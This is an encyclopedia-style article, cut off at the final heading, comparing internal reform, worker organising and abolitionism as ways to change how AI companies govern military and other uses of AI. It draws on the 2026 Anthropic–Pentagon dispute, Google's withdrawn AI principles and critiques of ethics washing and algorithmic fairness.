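# Worker organising and abolition as alternatives to reform inside AI companies

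## Corporate AI governance and the strategies for changing it

Corporate AI governance is the set of rules, teams and procedures by which a firm decides what AI it builds, sells and permits. Large technology companies set up most of these from about 2018, when they began to publish ethical principles for AI and appoint staff to apply them. Critics have tried to change the results in three main ways. Some press for better rules and stricter reviews through the firm's own channels. Others organise the workforce through petitions, refusals, strikes and unions, so that the people who build AI have a say in decisions about it. Abolitionists, whose tradition comes from the movements against slavery and prisons, want to end certain uses of AI or certain institutions that rely on it.

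On 12 November 2026, two British unions applied for a union ballot at Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory. They applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, a government body that settles disputes between employers and unions. Union representation would cover about 1,000 staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which relays reporting by WIRED. The staff behind the application object to the company's military contracts.

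### How a firm decides to build or sell an AI system

A proposal usually starts with a product team of engineers and designers, led by a product manager who sets priorities and prepares the product for release. If a customer wants a custom product, the sales and engineering staff who serve that customer draft the proposal. Specialist reviewers then assess the proposal, and executives settle whatever the reviewers cannot. The executives answer to a board of directors elected by shareholders. The reviewers are normally employees too, so they ultimately answer to the executives whose projects they review.

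Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describes the middle of this chain. An employee answers a few factual questions about the planned product, and an automated system matches the project with the requirements for its level of risk. A stricter "Sensitive Use" review follows if foreseeable use or misuse could affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. The Office of Responsible AI, the company's central policy team, conducts that review with the product's engineers. A council of corporate vice presidents, under Microsoft's president and its chief technology officer, sits above the office and holds quarterly oversight meetings. A board committee oversees the whole programme, as Microsoft's *Artificial Intelligence overview* explains.

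Between July 2025 and June 2026, Microsoft put more than 450 cases through Sensitive Use review, nearly 30 per cent of them custom systems for particular customers. That total measures the reviewers' workload, not how many projects they turned down. Microsoft says the reviewers give product teams "guidance", which does not make clear who has the final say when they disagree.

Google is more explicit about who can block a release, at least for models. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) says that a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind approves each model release, while applications that use the models go through separate expert reviews. The company also has an AGI Futures Council of senior managers and directors. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that could match people across most intellectual work. The council advises the board and management on long-term risks and opportunities,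 but it can only make recommendations.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, sets out who can approve development and release in its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Under version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, internal experts draft a report on the risks of the company's models and other staff criticise the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release can go ahead. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees, after the decision. The board and the trust must approve the report only when the case for proceeding relies heavily on a comparison with the risks that other developers' systems already pose. The officer also checks major contracts against the policy.

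Ordinary employees have a smaller role in governance. Anthropic lets staff with regular clearance read the unredacted reports and accepts anonymous complaints about breaches of the policy. Microsoft has revised its whistleblower process to cover concerns about AI. These arrangements give staff information and a way to complain, but executives still make the decisions.

Even product managers have less power to stop a bad product than engineers and ethics specialists often assume. For *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 product managers in the United States and surveyed 303 people in product roles across several countries. The managers described themselves as "guardrails" who uphold standards set by senior leaders. On their own initiative, they could protect private data or ask about a model's limitations, but they needed backing from above to run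 audits or delay launches. About 25 per cent of the survey respondents had audited a generative AI tool, and 14 per cent had done adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. One interviewee said that "promotions and rewards are very tied to shipping stuff".

Respondents who said their leaders were committed to responsible AI had roughly two to four and a half times the odds of having adopted any given practice. The survey cannot show that the commitment caused the adoption, and many respondents worked in manufacturing, retail or finance rather than at AI laboratories. Still, the interviews, mostly with people in the technology industry, suggest the same link.

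### What binds management and what management can withdraw

Companies govern AI in a few ways. They publish principles, which are short statements of what they will and will not do. Microsoft has six, including fairness, transparency and accountability. Ethics or safety teams turn these principles into requirements and help product teams meet them. Review boards, such as Google's, assess particular launches or contracts.

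Usage policies set limits on what customers may do with a product. Microsoft writes its policy into its product terms, so a customer who deliberately gets round a safety filter breaks a contract. The company also limits its own development and deployment with a list of "restricted uses". Its Office of Responsible AI defines the list and updates it periodically, according to Microsoft's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*.

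Safety frameworks are the newest of these instruments. A developer uses one to explain how it will test its most capable models for catastrophic dangers, such as helping someone make biological weapons, and what precautions it will take. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research organisation GovAI.

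Usage policies bind customers, while the rest bind employees, who can lose their jobs for ignoring them. The latter bind senior management only for as long as senior management chooses. Google's AI principles are an example. In 2018, after an outcry over its work on the US military's Project Maven, Google let the contract lapse and promised not to develop weapons or certain surveillance systems, according to the privacy group EPIC's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025). Google removed the promises in February 2025. When a reporter asked about the change, a spokesperson pointed to a blog post that did not mention them (Fortune, 2025).

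Anthropic's framework originally committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Version 3.0 dropped that commitment. Anthropic argued that a developer who stopped alone would fall behind and might leave less careful rivals in the lead. An executive told TIME, as Semafor reported, that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to favour it on balance. They point out that a footnote in the older policy allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if competitors failed to match them. On that reading, the company gave up less than its critics supposed, though the critics could fairly reply that many people had taken the promise as binding and Anthropic had not corrected them.

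Anthropic (2026) called the framework "voluntary" when it announced the new version. The company's public log lists eight versions between September 2023 and May 2026. Some revisions add constraints. In April 2026, for example, the company gave the trust the power to request outside review of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers (Anthropic, 2026).

Legislation can remove some of this discretion. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it (Mondaq). A developer that breaks its framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation (Morrison Foerster, 2025). The law also forbids retaliation against employees who report safety risks and requires large developers to maintain an anonymous reporting channel (National Law Review).

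The statute constrains developers, but only narrowly. A developer may modify its framework if it publishes the new version. The maximum penalty for one violation is $1 million, or 0.2 per cent of the $500 million in annual revenue above which a developer counts as large. The duty concerns catastrophic risks from models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. Training a conventional image-recognition system takes far fewer, so a firm could normally sell one to an army without the statute applying.

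### Three strategies and one contract

Suppose a firm has offered an army software that identifies vehicles and people in drone images. Under criteria like Microsoft's, the sale would almost certainly go to a sensitive-use review, because a mistaken identification could get someone killed. A critic's next step would depend on their strategy for changing the firm's governance.

Internal reform is an attempt to change a firm's AI through the firm's own channels, without changing who owns the firm or who has final authority over it. If the firm is selling software that identifies military vehicles, for example, reformers might measure how often it mistakes a farm truck for a military one, insist that a person confirm every identification, write forbidden uses into the contract and arrange for audits. They might also advise the firm to refuse the sale. In either case, the executives decide whether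 to accept the reformers' proposals.

Worker organisers are concerned with who decides how a system is used. They can object even if the software is accurate and the contract careful, because the people who built the system had no say in where it went. They rely on collective action, which workers take together, such as a letter, refusal, walkout, strike or union drive. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, left the company in October 2026 as an individual protest over its current military contracts. Her former colleagues have acted collectively by applying for a union ballot. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that the organisers hope to negotiate a right to refuse certain projects on ethical grounds if the union wins recognition, meaning that the employer must accept it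 as the body that bargains for those staff. Such a right would not determine whether the drone software gets built, because enough engineers might be willing to build it.

A tech worker is anyone employed or contracted in the technology industry. This includes engineers who design recognition software, contractors who draw boxes around trucks in thousands of training images, and warehouse staff at a company that sells both books and cloud computing.

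Abolitionists ask whether a system should exist at all. If the targeting itself is wrong, more accurate software may only make the army better at it, and having a human confirm each target does not remove the objection. An abolitionist would try to end the contract and then keep a competitor from picking it up, and might also oppose the military programme behind it. Abolitionists accept partial measures that weaken the system and strengthen the people who want to go further, and call these non-reformist reforms. A ban on the army buying targeting software could qualify, but an accuracy standard for it probably would not.

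Organisers and abolitionists both want structural change, meaning a change in who holds power over AI or in whether an institution exists, not only in its rules. But they can want very different changes. A union veto over military work and an army without drones would both be structural changes, and a person could easily support one and reject the other. Reformers, organisers and abolitionists may nonetheless all sign the same petition against a military contract.

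### Where the positions part

Much of the disagreement is about whether reforms last. Reformers can cite the safety frameworks, which began as one company's voluntary policy and which, Williams and Freund note, legislators in California, New York and the European Union have since built on. Critics can cite Google's principles as evidence that reforms don't last, and they also make the stronger claim that firms tend to absorb reforms, adopting them in a form that leaves the criticised practice intact or even strengthens it. A rule is poor evidence for either side until keeping it would mean a sacrifice, such as losing a large contract or falling behind a rival.

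Organisers, by contrast, need to show that employees can stop a deployment. The employees' power depends on how hard they are to replace, how many of them will act, and whether another firm takes over the work. If their employer withdraws and a competitor delivers the same software to the army six months later, they have changed their employer's conduct but the army still has its system. Organisers may count that as a success, but abolitionists would struggle to.

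The law generally requires employers with a recognised union to negotiate over matters such as pay and hours. It is much less clear whether they must also negotiate over which products to build or which customers to serve, so a union could win a recognition vote and still have no legal right to negotiate over a drone contract.

It is also uncertain whose interests an organised workforce represents. A well-paid engineer in London, a contractor labelling images for an outsourcing company and a family living under a drone's flight path have different things at stake, and only the first two could join the union. Colleagues disagree about unionising, too. Bot Mutiny reports that Google DeepMind's spokesperson told WIRED the company had listened both to staff who want a union and to staff who oppose one.

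Finally, the strategies may help or hinder each other. A walkout may make an executive more open to the ethics team's proposals, or it may lead the executive to see every internal critic as a troublemaker and stop listening to the ethics team too. The strategies can also conflict within a union. A union needs majority support, which may have to include people who would happily work for the army on better terms, and a demand to abolish that work could drive them away.

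## The case for reform from inside the firm

Reformers who work inside AI companies argue mainly that they have better access than outsiders. They can test a system before its release, while the company can still change it. They also know which safeguards would take a week to build and which would ruin the product, so they can propose changes that executives might accept. Outsiders know much less, even when they are paying customers. One product manager who works with other developers' models told Smith and colleagues that they couldn't tell "what biases went into tuning those machines", and a legislator or campaigner would struggle to find out more.

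Companies can also act faster than legislatures. Anthropic had a safety framework two years before California required one.

Employees who leave lose most of the access and influence they had inside the firm. Anthropic's former staff, for example, presumably cannot read its unredacted risk reports. On this view, an engineer who resigns over a military contract objects once, and the firm then hires a replacement who is less opposed to such work.

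The argument's weakness is that an employee can know about a flaw but lack the authority to fix it. People who stay to keep their influence can also always find a reason not to use it yet.

### When internal work changes a product

According to Smith and colleagues, a 2023 study by Ali and colleagues found that professional ethicists in technology companies spent much of their time negotiating with product managers for resources. The ethicists presented their proposals as improvements to the product and asked to join projects early. Widder and colleagues found the same year that software engineers saw product managers as the people they had to convince. Presenting ethics as product quality works well when a fairer product is also a better one, but it is much less useful when the ethical choice is to sell nothing.

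The product managers whom Smith and colleagues interviewed and surveyed did not think they had that much power. About 80 per cent of the survey respondents had adopted at least one responsible practice, but the most common was protecting private data, which rarely delays a launch. Asked what made responsible use difficult, 77 per cent chose a lack of clarity about what "responsibility" looks like, and 37 per cent chose a lack of incentives. Some interviewees, usually at larger companies, assumed that another team had dealt with the problem. "I'm just trusting my colleagues have already approved this," one said. This complicates the argument from access, because an insider at a big firm may see only a small part of the system.

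Company policy seems to matter a good deal. Respondents whose employers had a policy on generative AI had about twice the odds of having audited a tool and about 14 times the odds of having done adversarial testing. The second figure is probably imprecise, since only about 43 of the 303 respondents had done adversarial testing. Firms with riskier products may also be more likely both to write policies and to test. Still, the results fit what interviewees said about needing management's support for anything expensive.

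Sometimes a company turns a precaution into a standing procedure, which can outlast the employee who first asked for it. One interviewee described a tool in which product managers log each request for data, along with the data's licence and how it was collected. An approved request gets a number that goes into the product's record, where security, compliance or accounting staff can check it later.

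Smith and colleagues also cite a 2022 study of German start-ups by Sloane and Zakrzewski, who found that ethical practices took hold where staff treated them as a collective as well as an individual responsibility. The firms drew on habits of group decision-making common in German corporate governance. Sloane and Zakrzewski warned that firms in other countries may not share these habits, but their finding suggests that internal reform may work better where employees already have a say.

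Documenting a dataset costs a company very little, but in 2026 Anthropic had to decide whether to keep two of its rules and risk losing the US government as a customer.

### Anthropic's two exceptions

US intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The company wrote a looser usage policy for military work than for ordinary customers, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The military policy allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without human involvement. Anthropic could not technically enforce the policy or see what the military asked Claude to do, so it relied on the customer to honour the contract.

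In autumn 2025 the Department of Defense wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform. It told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in all the department's contracts for AI services.

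Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a different reason for each exception in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). On surveillance, he wrote that current law lets the government buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI can assemble these scattered records into a detailed picture of anyone's life. In his view, this surveillance was legal only because the law had not caught up with the technology. He objected to fully autonomous weapons because he considered current models too unreliable. He offered to work with the Pentagon to make them more reliable, but the department did not accept.

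In an email of 15 January to Emil Michael, the under secretary handling the talks, Amodei wrote that the proposals came from "our understanding of how these particular models behave". Reformers argue that the people who build a system know how it fails, and Amodei was making that argument to a customer. It supports the exception for weapons better than the one for surveillance, which depends on what a government should be free to do.

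Officials replied that a private company should not dictate how the government uses AI for national security. They also said they had no intention of conducting mass surveillance or swiftly deploying autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight*. Their point about authority is serious because voters can remove a government but not Anthropic's executives. A union that refused military work would face much the same objection.

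Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to the district court, he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said he had plenty of other vendors who had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers through whom an adversary might sabotage military systems. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February and pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

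At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with up to six months for departments such as Defense to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. The formal letter reached Anthropic on 4 March. According to Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, the letter was narrower than Hegseth's announcement and covered only the use of Claude directly in Pentagon contracts. The same day, Michael emailed Amodei about a draft agreement and wrote that "we are very close here".

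### OpenAI's deal

On the evening of 26 February, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that he shared Anthropic's limits and still hoped for a contract, Axios reported. Employees of OpenAI and Google signed a letter supporting Anthropic the same day. Altman announced an agreement the next day, hours after Anthropic repeated its refusal, according to Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department*. Elon Musk's xAI had already accepted the Pentagon's terms.

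OpenAI presented its agreement as stricter than Anthropic's. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three prohibited uses: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. But the contract allows "all lawful purposes", and its weapons clause applies only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy already requires human control. The clause does not forbid a weapon from acting alone if those rules permit it. OpenAI responds that the contract refers to the rules as they stood at signing, so the Pentagon could not loosen the restriction by changing them later.

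OpenAI also relies on technical controls that Anthropic did not have. Its models run only in the cloud, so the Pentagon cannot install them on a weapon. It operates its own safety filters, and some of its engineers and safety researchers have security clearances so that they can follow the work. The company says this lets it check for itself whether the military is respecting the limits. If the controls work as described, OpenAI can detect a breach more easily than Anthropic could. Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo, though he later apologised for the memo's tone.

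On 2 March OpenAI and the Pentagon amended their agreement to ban deliberately tracking Americans, including with personal data bought from commercial sources, a gap Amodei had described four days earlier. The Pentagon also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, could not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. Reformers can fairly cite the amendment as a gain that OpenAI won by staying in the negotiations. But Anthropic's refusal had just made surveillance a public controversy, which probably helped OpenAI win the amendment. Its wording, such as "intentionally" and "deliberate", also leaves room for incidental collection.

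It is unclear whether Anthropic could have had the same contract. A State Department official quoted by Engadget said the company had rejected the same compromise. OpenAI said it did not know why Anthropic had failed to reach a deal, asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every lab, and opposed the designation.

### The cost and the court cases

Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon had been worth up to $200 million. When the company asked judges to suspend the designation, it forecast in its evidence that other customers could cancel business worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

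Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had designated it under two separate laws. In California, the district judge, Lin (2026), issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March that restored the earlier position but left the Pentagon free to choose other suppliers. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, holding that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its criticism, denied it a hearing beforehand and misused the procurement law. The court found that Anthropic cannot view, alter or shut down a model once the military has deployed it, contrary to the government's claim that the company might sabotage its models during a military operation.

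The federal appeals court in Washington, which is handling the other designation, refused to suspend it in April and described the harm to Anthropic as a "relatively contained risk". At the May hearing, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September. The majority held that weighing the risks of a new technology was part of the secretary's job.

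On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) argues that the court will probably agree, having overturned rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018. The second designation stands until the court agrees.

The Pentagon has largely replaced Claude. Michael told reporters in September that about 90 per cent of its classified work had moved to other companies' models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The work already moved included everything on Maven, the Palantir system that grew out of the project Google abandoned after its 2018 protests. Michael said that users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better", though he had an interest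 in saying so. He also said that the Pentagon had been wrong to depend on a single model. A supplier that refuses a request will have less influence once the department has several to choose from.

### What the refusal protected

Anthropic kept its two rules even though doing so meant losing a major customer. This is the strongest evidence reformers have that a voluntary limit can survive commercial pressure. It also fits what product managers told Smith and colleagues about the importance of leadership, because the rules depended on the chief executive's willingness to defend them. No law required the decision, and Amodei and his colleagues made it without an employee vote. In the same month, the company dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards fell short. A future chief executive could drop the two rules just as easily.

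Anthropic refused to sign a contract it thought dangerous, but the military still got comparable models for its classified work. The refusal therefore preserved Anthropic's integrity more than it protected anyone the Pentagon might watch or target. A reformer could reply that OpenAI's ban on tracking Americans with purchased data is a real gain for the public, and that Anthropic's refusal helped bring it about.

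The limits were also narrow compared with the work Anthropic was happy to do. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports on more than 400 pages of contract documents, many heavily redacted, that The Intercept obtained through a freedom of information lawsuit. In July 2025 Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each signed a contract worth up to $200 million to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The intended uses ranged from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting" and automated decision-making, and the prototypes became the basis for tools now running on the Pentagon's classified networks.

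All four contracts went well beyond a sale of software and provided for a two-way exchange of data between the company and the military. Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI and military conflict, told Biddle that engineers were "working in lockstep" with the department on systems for surveillance, targeting and killing. She was interpreting the contract terms, which do not establish what each company's model did in any particular operation.

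Amodei had always openly supported military work. In his statement of 26 February, he listed intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations among Claude's uses, called partially autonomous weapons "vital to the defense of democracy", and said fully autonomous ones might one day prove critical too. After the designation, he offered to keep supplying the Pentagon at nominal cost, with help from Anthropic's engineers, while it switched to other models. His two rules would still have allowed software that picks out vehicles and people in drone footage abroad and leaves a soldier to approve each strike.

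## The argument that firms absorb reform

Anthropic kept its two rules despite a threat from the Pentagon, but the rules allowed most of the military work its critics object to. People who think firms absorb reform would have predicted such a limited concession to critics.

Firms can absorb a reform in several ways. A company may offer principles when legislators are considering a law, or fix one flaw when critics objected to the whole system. It may hire its critics, fund them, or make a promise and later withdraw it. The evidence is much stronger for some of these than for others.

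### Principles in place of laws

When people demand regulation of a new technology, a company or a government can respond with a code of ethics. If the code satisfies enough of them, the demand for a law weakens. Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, argued that this was already happening with AI. He credits the term "ethics washing" to a talk that Chris Marsden, a scholar of internet law, gave in May 2018. The term, a play on "greenwashing", describes using ethics talk or ethics bodies to look responsible while avoiding binding rules. In the related practice of "ethics shopping", a firm picks whichever set of principles restricts it least.

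Wagner's corporate example was DeepMind, which had received the health records of 1.6 million people from a London hospital trust without a legal basis. He recalls that a member of DeepMind's ethics team kept insisting at a conference panel that the company acted ethically, and blamed the British government for the breach. She may well have used ethics to change the subject, but ethics had not prevented legal scrutiny, as Britain's data protection regulator had already ruled in 2017 that the trust broke the law.

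Wagner also criticised the European Commission, which in 2018 planned to base ethics guidelines for AI on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The Charter was already law, so he asked why the Commission did not simply call for its implementation. If rights became guidelines, people could not enforce them in court. The Commission threatened stricter regulation without saying what would trigger it, and Wagner suspected that companies would have to violate the guidelines often and publicly before it acted.

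In 2024, however, the EU adopted the AI Act, a binding law with large fines. The guidelines may have delayed regulation, and six years is a long time in AI, but they did not prevent it. California's SB 53 also counts against the strong version of Wagner's argument, because it made a voluntary practice, publishing a safety framework, a legal duty. Anthropic counts such laws among the successes of its own framework. Voluntary codes may influence the content of laws more than they prevent them. Legislators who start from the companies' own documents will probably write duties the companies can easily meet.

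Wagner still wanted companies to pursue ethics. He proposed six minimum conditions for taking an ethics code seriously: early and regular involvement of everyone with a stake in it, independent oversight, open decision procedures, a stable and justified list of standards, no use of ethics as a substitute for legal rights, and a clear statement of what happens when the code and the law conflict.

### Repairing the measurable flaw

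When people object to a system because they think the institution using it is unjust, the system's makers may treat this as a complaint about error rates, correct the errors and present the result as fair. *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (Green, 2022) argues that much research on fairness in machine learning encourages this, because researchers examine a single decision in isolation from the conditions around it.

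His main example is COMPAS, a program that many US courts use to predict whether a defendant awaiting trial will reoffend. Judges see the prediction when deciding whether to release the defendant. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica examined its use in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants with no new arrest within two years, Black defendants were 1.9 times as likely as white defendants to have received a "high risk" label. Northpointe, which made the program, replied that the label was fair because it implied the same probability of reoffending for both groups.

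The two sides used different definitions of fairness. ProPublica wanted what researchers call separation, which means every group has the same rates of false alarms and missed cases. Northpointe wanted sufficiency, which means people with the same prediction reoffend at the same rate, whatever their group.

A program can rarely satisfy both standards. For example, suppose that in each of two groups of 1,000 defendants, 60 per cent of the people labelled high risk reoffend, as do 20 per cent of those labelled low risk. The program then meets the sufficiency standard. If 400 people in the first group reoffend, the program must have labelled 500 as high risk, because 60 per cent of 500 plus 20 per cent of 500 is 400. Of the 600 people who do not reoffend, 200 were labelled high risk, a false-alarm rate of 33 per cent. If 300 people in the second group reoffend, the program must have labelled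 250 as high risk. Of the 700 who do not reoffend, 100 were labelled high risk, a false-alarm rate of 14 per cent. The conflict disappears only if the groups reoffend at the same rate or the program predicts perfectly.

Researchers created benchmarks for comparing such definitions, and IBM and Google sponsored software based on them. Green notes that machine-learning models typically satisfy sufficiency by default, so a vendor can often meet that standard without changing anything. Neither definition addresses whether courts should jail people before trial based on a prediction.

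In *Rethinking Fairness*, Weinberg (2022) surveyed 58 critiques of this research and found the same complaint in several. Ochigame and colleagues, for example, argued that treating fairness as a property of the algorithm excludes reforms that would imprison fewer people, such as ending cash bail or mandatory minimum sentences.

Weinberg also recounts Ochigame's history of a much older dispute over insurance. Civil rights and feminist activists in the United States objected to insurers pricing policies by risk category. To avoid regulation, the industry presented fairness as a complex technical matter, best judged by the accuracy of its statistics. The dispute then shifted from whether insurers should sort people this way to whether they predicted risk correctly. In the 1970s, credit-scoring companies also appealed to statistical objectivity to stop a proposed ban on their scores.

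The insurers clearly gained from the narrower question, but measurement does not always help the people who run a system. ProPublica made COMPAS controversial by measuring its errors, and a defendant the program wrongly marks as dangerous has good reason to want a better one. Green wants reformers to reduce the inequalities that feed into a decision and the harm it does to people it goes against, but he does not propose giving up on algorithms. A court might, for instance, respond to a high score by helping someone get to their hearings.

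### Ethics staff and their managers

A company can also hire people to raise objections while keeping control over how it responds. Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and danah boyd studied these employees, whom they called "ethics owners", in *Owning Ethics* (2019), drawing partly on interviews in Silicon Valley. They found that ethics owners had to work within their companies' existing beliefs that talented engineers know best, that problems have technical solutions, and that the market sets the limits of what a firm can do. An ethics owner would have found it much easier to reconcile a new checklist with these beliefs than an argument that a profitable product should not exist.

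The best-known example of this dependence is Google's treatment of Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who co-led its Ethical AI team. In 2020 they wrote a paper with outside scholars, including the linguist Emily Bender, about the dangers of large language models. It covered the energy the models consume, the prejudices in the text they are trained on, and the risk that people will mistake fluent output for understanding. Google was already using such models in its search engine.

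Managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of its Google authors. She asked who had objected and why, and said that if the company would not meet her conditions, she would agree a date to leave. On 2 December 2020 Google told her it accepted her resignation with immediate effect. Gebru said she had not resigned and that Google had fired her. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, said the paper ignored relevant work and fell below the company's standard for publication. Google also objected to an email to colleagues in which she had criticised its diversity efforts.

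Mitchell then used a script to search her own messages for evidence of how the company had treated Gebru. Google locked her account in January 2021 and fired her on 19 February. It said she had broken its code of conduct and security policies by moving confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company.

*The State of AI Ethics Report Volume 4* (Montreal AI Ethics Institute, 2021) summarised several articles about Gebru's departure. In one of those articles, Alex Hanna and Meredith Whittaker presented her departure as evidence of a crisis in the whole field.

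The two sides still disagree about why Gebru and Mitchell lost their jobs, but they agree that Google's managers controlled both the approval of research and the employment of the researchers. "Absorption" is an odd word for what happened, because Google absorbed the Ethical AI team only while it published work the company could accept, and expelled the team's leaders when that stopped. Google also did not suppress the paper, which appeared in March 2021 and became one of the most widely read critiques of language models.

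Google kept an ethics programme and put it under a new vice president. Microsoft disbanded its Ethics and Society team in March 2023 but kept its Office of Responsible AI. An outsider who judged either company by whether it had ethics staff would have noticed no change.

### Companies that fund their critics

Academics do not report to technology companies' managers, but many receive funding from these companies. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), by Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla, compares this funding with the research grants that tobacco companies used to improve their image, influence which questions scientists studied and find sympathetic experts. The Abdallas found that, at four leading North American universities, more than half of the computer science faculty whose funding they could trace had received money from large technology companies. Learning what the money changed would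 require comparing the conclusions of funded and unfunded researchers.

Whittaker, who had worked at Google, argued in *The Steep Cost of Capture* (2021) that academics depend on companies for more than grants. Modern AI research requires computing power and data that a few companies control, so academics who refuse a company's money may still need its computers. Meg Young, Michael Katell and P. M. Krafft (2022) applied the argument to FAccT, the main academic conference on fairness and accountability in computing. They drew a comparison with medicine, where researchers have long recognised a conflict of interest when a company funds evaluations of its own products.

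Weinberg's survey is a case of this. Her funding came from a programme that the US National Science Foundation ran with Amazon. She writes that the programme was based on the assumption that AI is beneficial and was meant to promote public acceptance of it. She used the money to publish 58 critics' objections to the kind of research the programme supported, and criticised the programme in the same article. Amazon's funding evidently did not prevent her criticism, but a company can tolerate a critical survey in an academic journal far more easily than a campaign against one of its contracts.

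Sometimes the same person works for both an AI ethics institute and a technology company. Abhishek Gupta, who founded the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, was also a machine-learning engineer at Microsoft and a member of one of its responsible AI boards. The institute disclosed this in its 2021 report.

### Google's AI Principles

Google announced its AI Principles in June 2018, during the employee protests over Project Maven. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, listed seven objectives for Google's AI work and four kinds of application it would not pursue. He ruled out weapons and anything else whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people or directly help someone injure them. He also ruled out surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms", technologies likely to cause overall harm, and technologies whose purpose went against international law and human rights.

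The wording left the company plenty of room for interpretation. A generous reader could say that the principal purpose of software for analysing drone footage is to gather intelligence. Pichai also wrote that Google would continue to work with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training and recruitment.

Still, the Principles seem to have cost Google business at first. In October 2018 it dropped out of the competition for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion. The company said it could not be sure the work would fit its Principles, though it also lacked some of the government certifications the contract required. The Pentagon later cancelled JEDI and replaced it with a $9 billion contract divided among several suppliers. Google won a share in December 2022, according to The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military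 work*. Its pledge on weapons had not changed in the meantime, so either the new contract was easier to reconcile with the pledge or Google had begun to interpret it more loosely.

On 26 March 2019 the company announced an external council to help it apply the Principles. It closed the council about a week later, after employees and others objected to one of the members.

In February 2025 Google removed all four of its prohibitions. The new Principles commit Google to "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" and still refer to international law and human rights, but they do not make clear which contracts Google would refuse. A blog post co-written by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, cited "a global competition taking place for AI leadership". Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International condemned the change.

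By March 2026 Google had made AI agents available to the Pentagon's workforce of three million for unclassified tasks such as summarising meetings and building budgets. The 2018 pledge would have allowed these tasks. Its removal mattered more in April, when, according to The Next Web, Google was negotiating a deal for classified work that would permit "all lawful uses" of its AI.

Google's pledge strongly supports the case against internal reform. Google made the pledge in 2018, when its employees were angry, expanded its military business while the pledge was in force, and dropped the pledge after that business had become much more valuable. Google's leaders may have been sincere in 2018 and later changed their minds about what democracies needed, but the result was the same for anyone who had relied on the pledge.

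### Anthropic's promise to pause

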